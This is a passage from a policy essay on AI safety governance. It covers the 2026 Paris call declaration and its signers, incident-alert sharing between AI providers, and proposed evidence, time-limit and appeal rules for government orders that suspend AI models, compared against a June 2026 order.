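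The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signers and leaves the text open to others. The Dutch government's list from the next day has nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

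Moonshot isn't on either list, although American companies spend more on its open-weight models than on any other developer's. Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both signed. Their sites distribute many open-weight models, so alerting them could at least slow the spread of a dangerous one.

Developers including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed an EU code of practice that commits them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Neither commitment requires them to warn other providers. The G7 countries also discussed incident sharing at their 2026 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but the leaders' texts didn't mention the group's existing reporting framework.

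For an alert system to work, every provider would need staff to read and check alerts day and night. Companies might not report a fault for fear of losing customers. Attackers could learn the technique from a detailed alert, but a vague one would be hard to act on. Providers could reduce this problem by sending the details first to those able to fix the fault and publishing them later, as software companies often do with security flaws.

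### Shutdown orders with evidence, time limits and appeal

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also wants the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. Those principles leave the details open. The table compares the June 2026 order with one possible set of rules.

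| | June 2026 order | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Verbal at first; few details in the letter | Written technical evidence to the provider and a judge within 48 hours, in confidence if necessary |
| Scope | Two models from one company | The dangerous ability, in every hosted model known to have it |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | 14 days, then only with a judge's approval |
| Appeal | No provision in the later letter that reserved the right to reimpose controls | A hearing within 5 days |
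| Customers | No protection | An explanation where it is safe to give one, and continued access for unaffected work where the provider can separate it |

Under these rules, a government could still stop a model immediately and defend its decision afterwards. The 14-day limit would have made little difference in June, because it would have expired on June 26, four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. A hearing by June 17 might have mattered more, because a judge could have asked the government to show what made Fable 5 more dangerous than other models.

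Ordinary courts may be too slow to review such orders. After the federal ban in February, Anthropic waited about four weeks for a preliminary injunction, longer than the suspension of Fable 5 lasted. A faster process would need a law, judges who can see secret evidence, independent technical advisers and providers willing to open their models to testing. This would cost money, and a judge might lift an order that later turned out to be justified.

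Judges might also defer to officials on national security and approve every extension. And officials can avoid the process by asking a company to act voluntarily. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request, there may have been no formal order for a court to review. Even a well-designed American law would leave copies running on private machines abroad, and foreign customers might have no right to challenge an order that cut them off. A treaty could give them that right, but countries would first have to agree on which dangers justify a shutdown.
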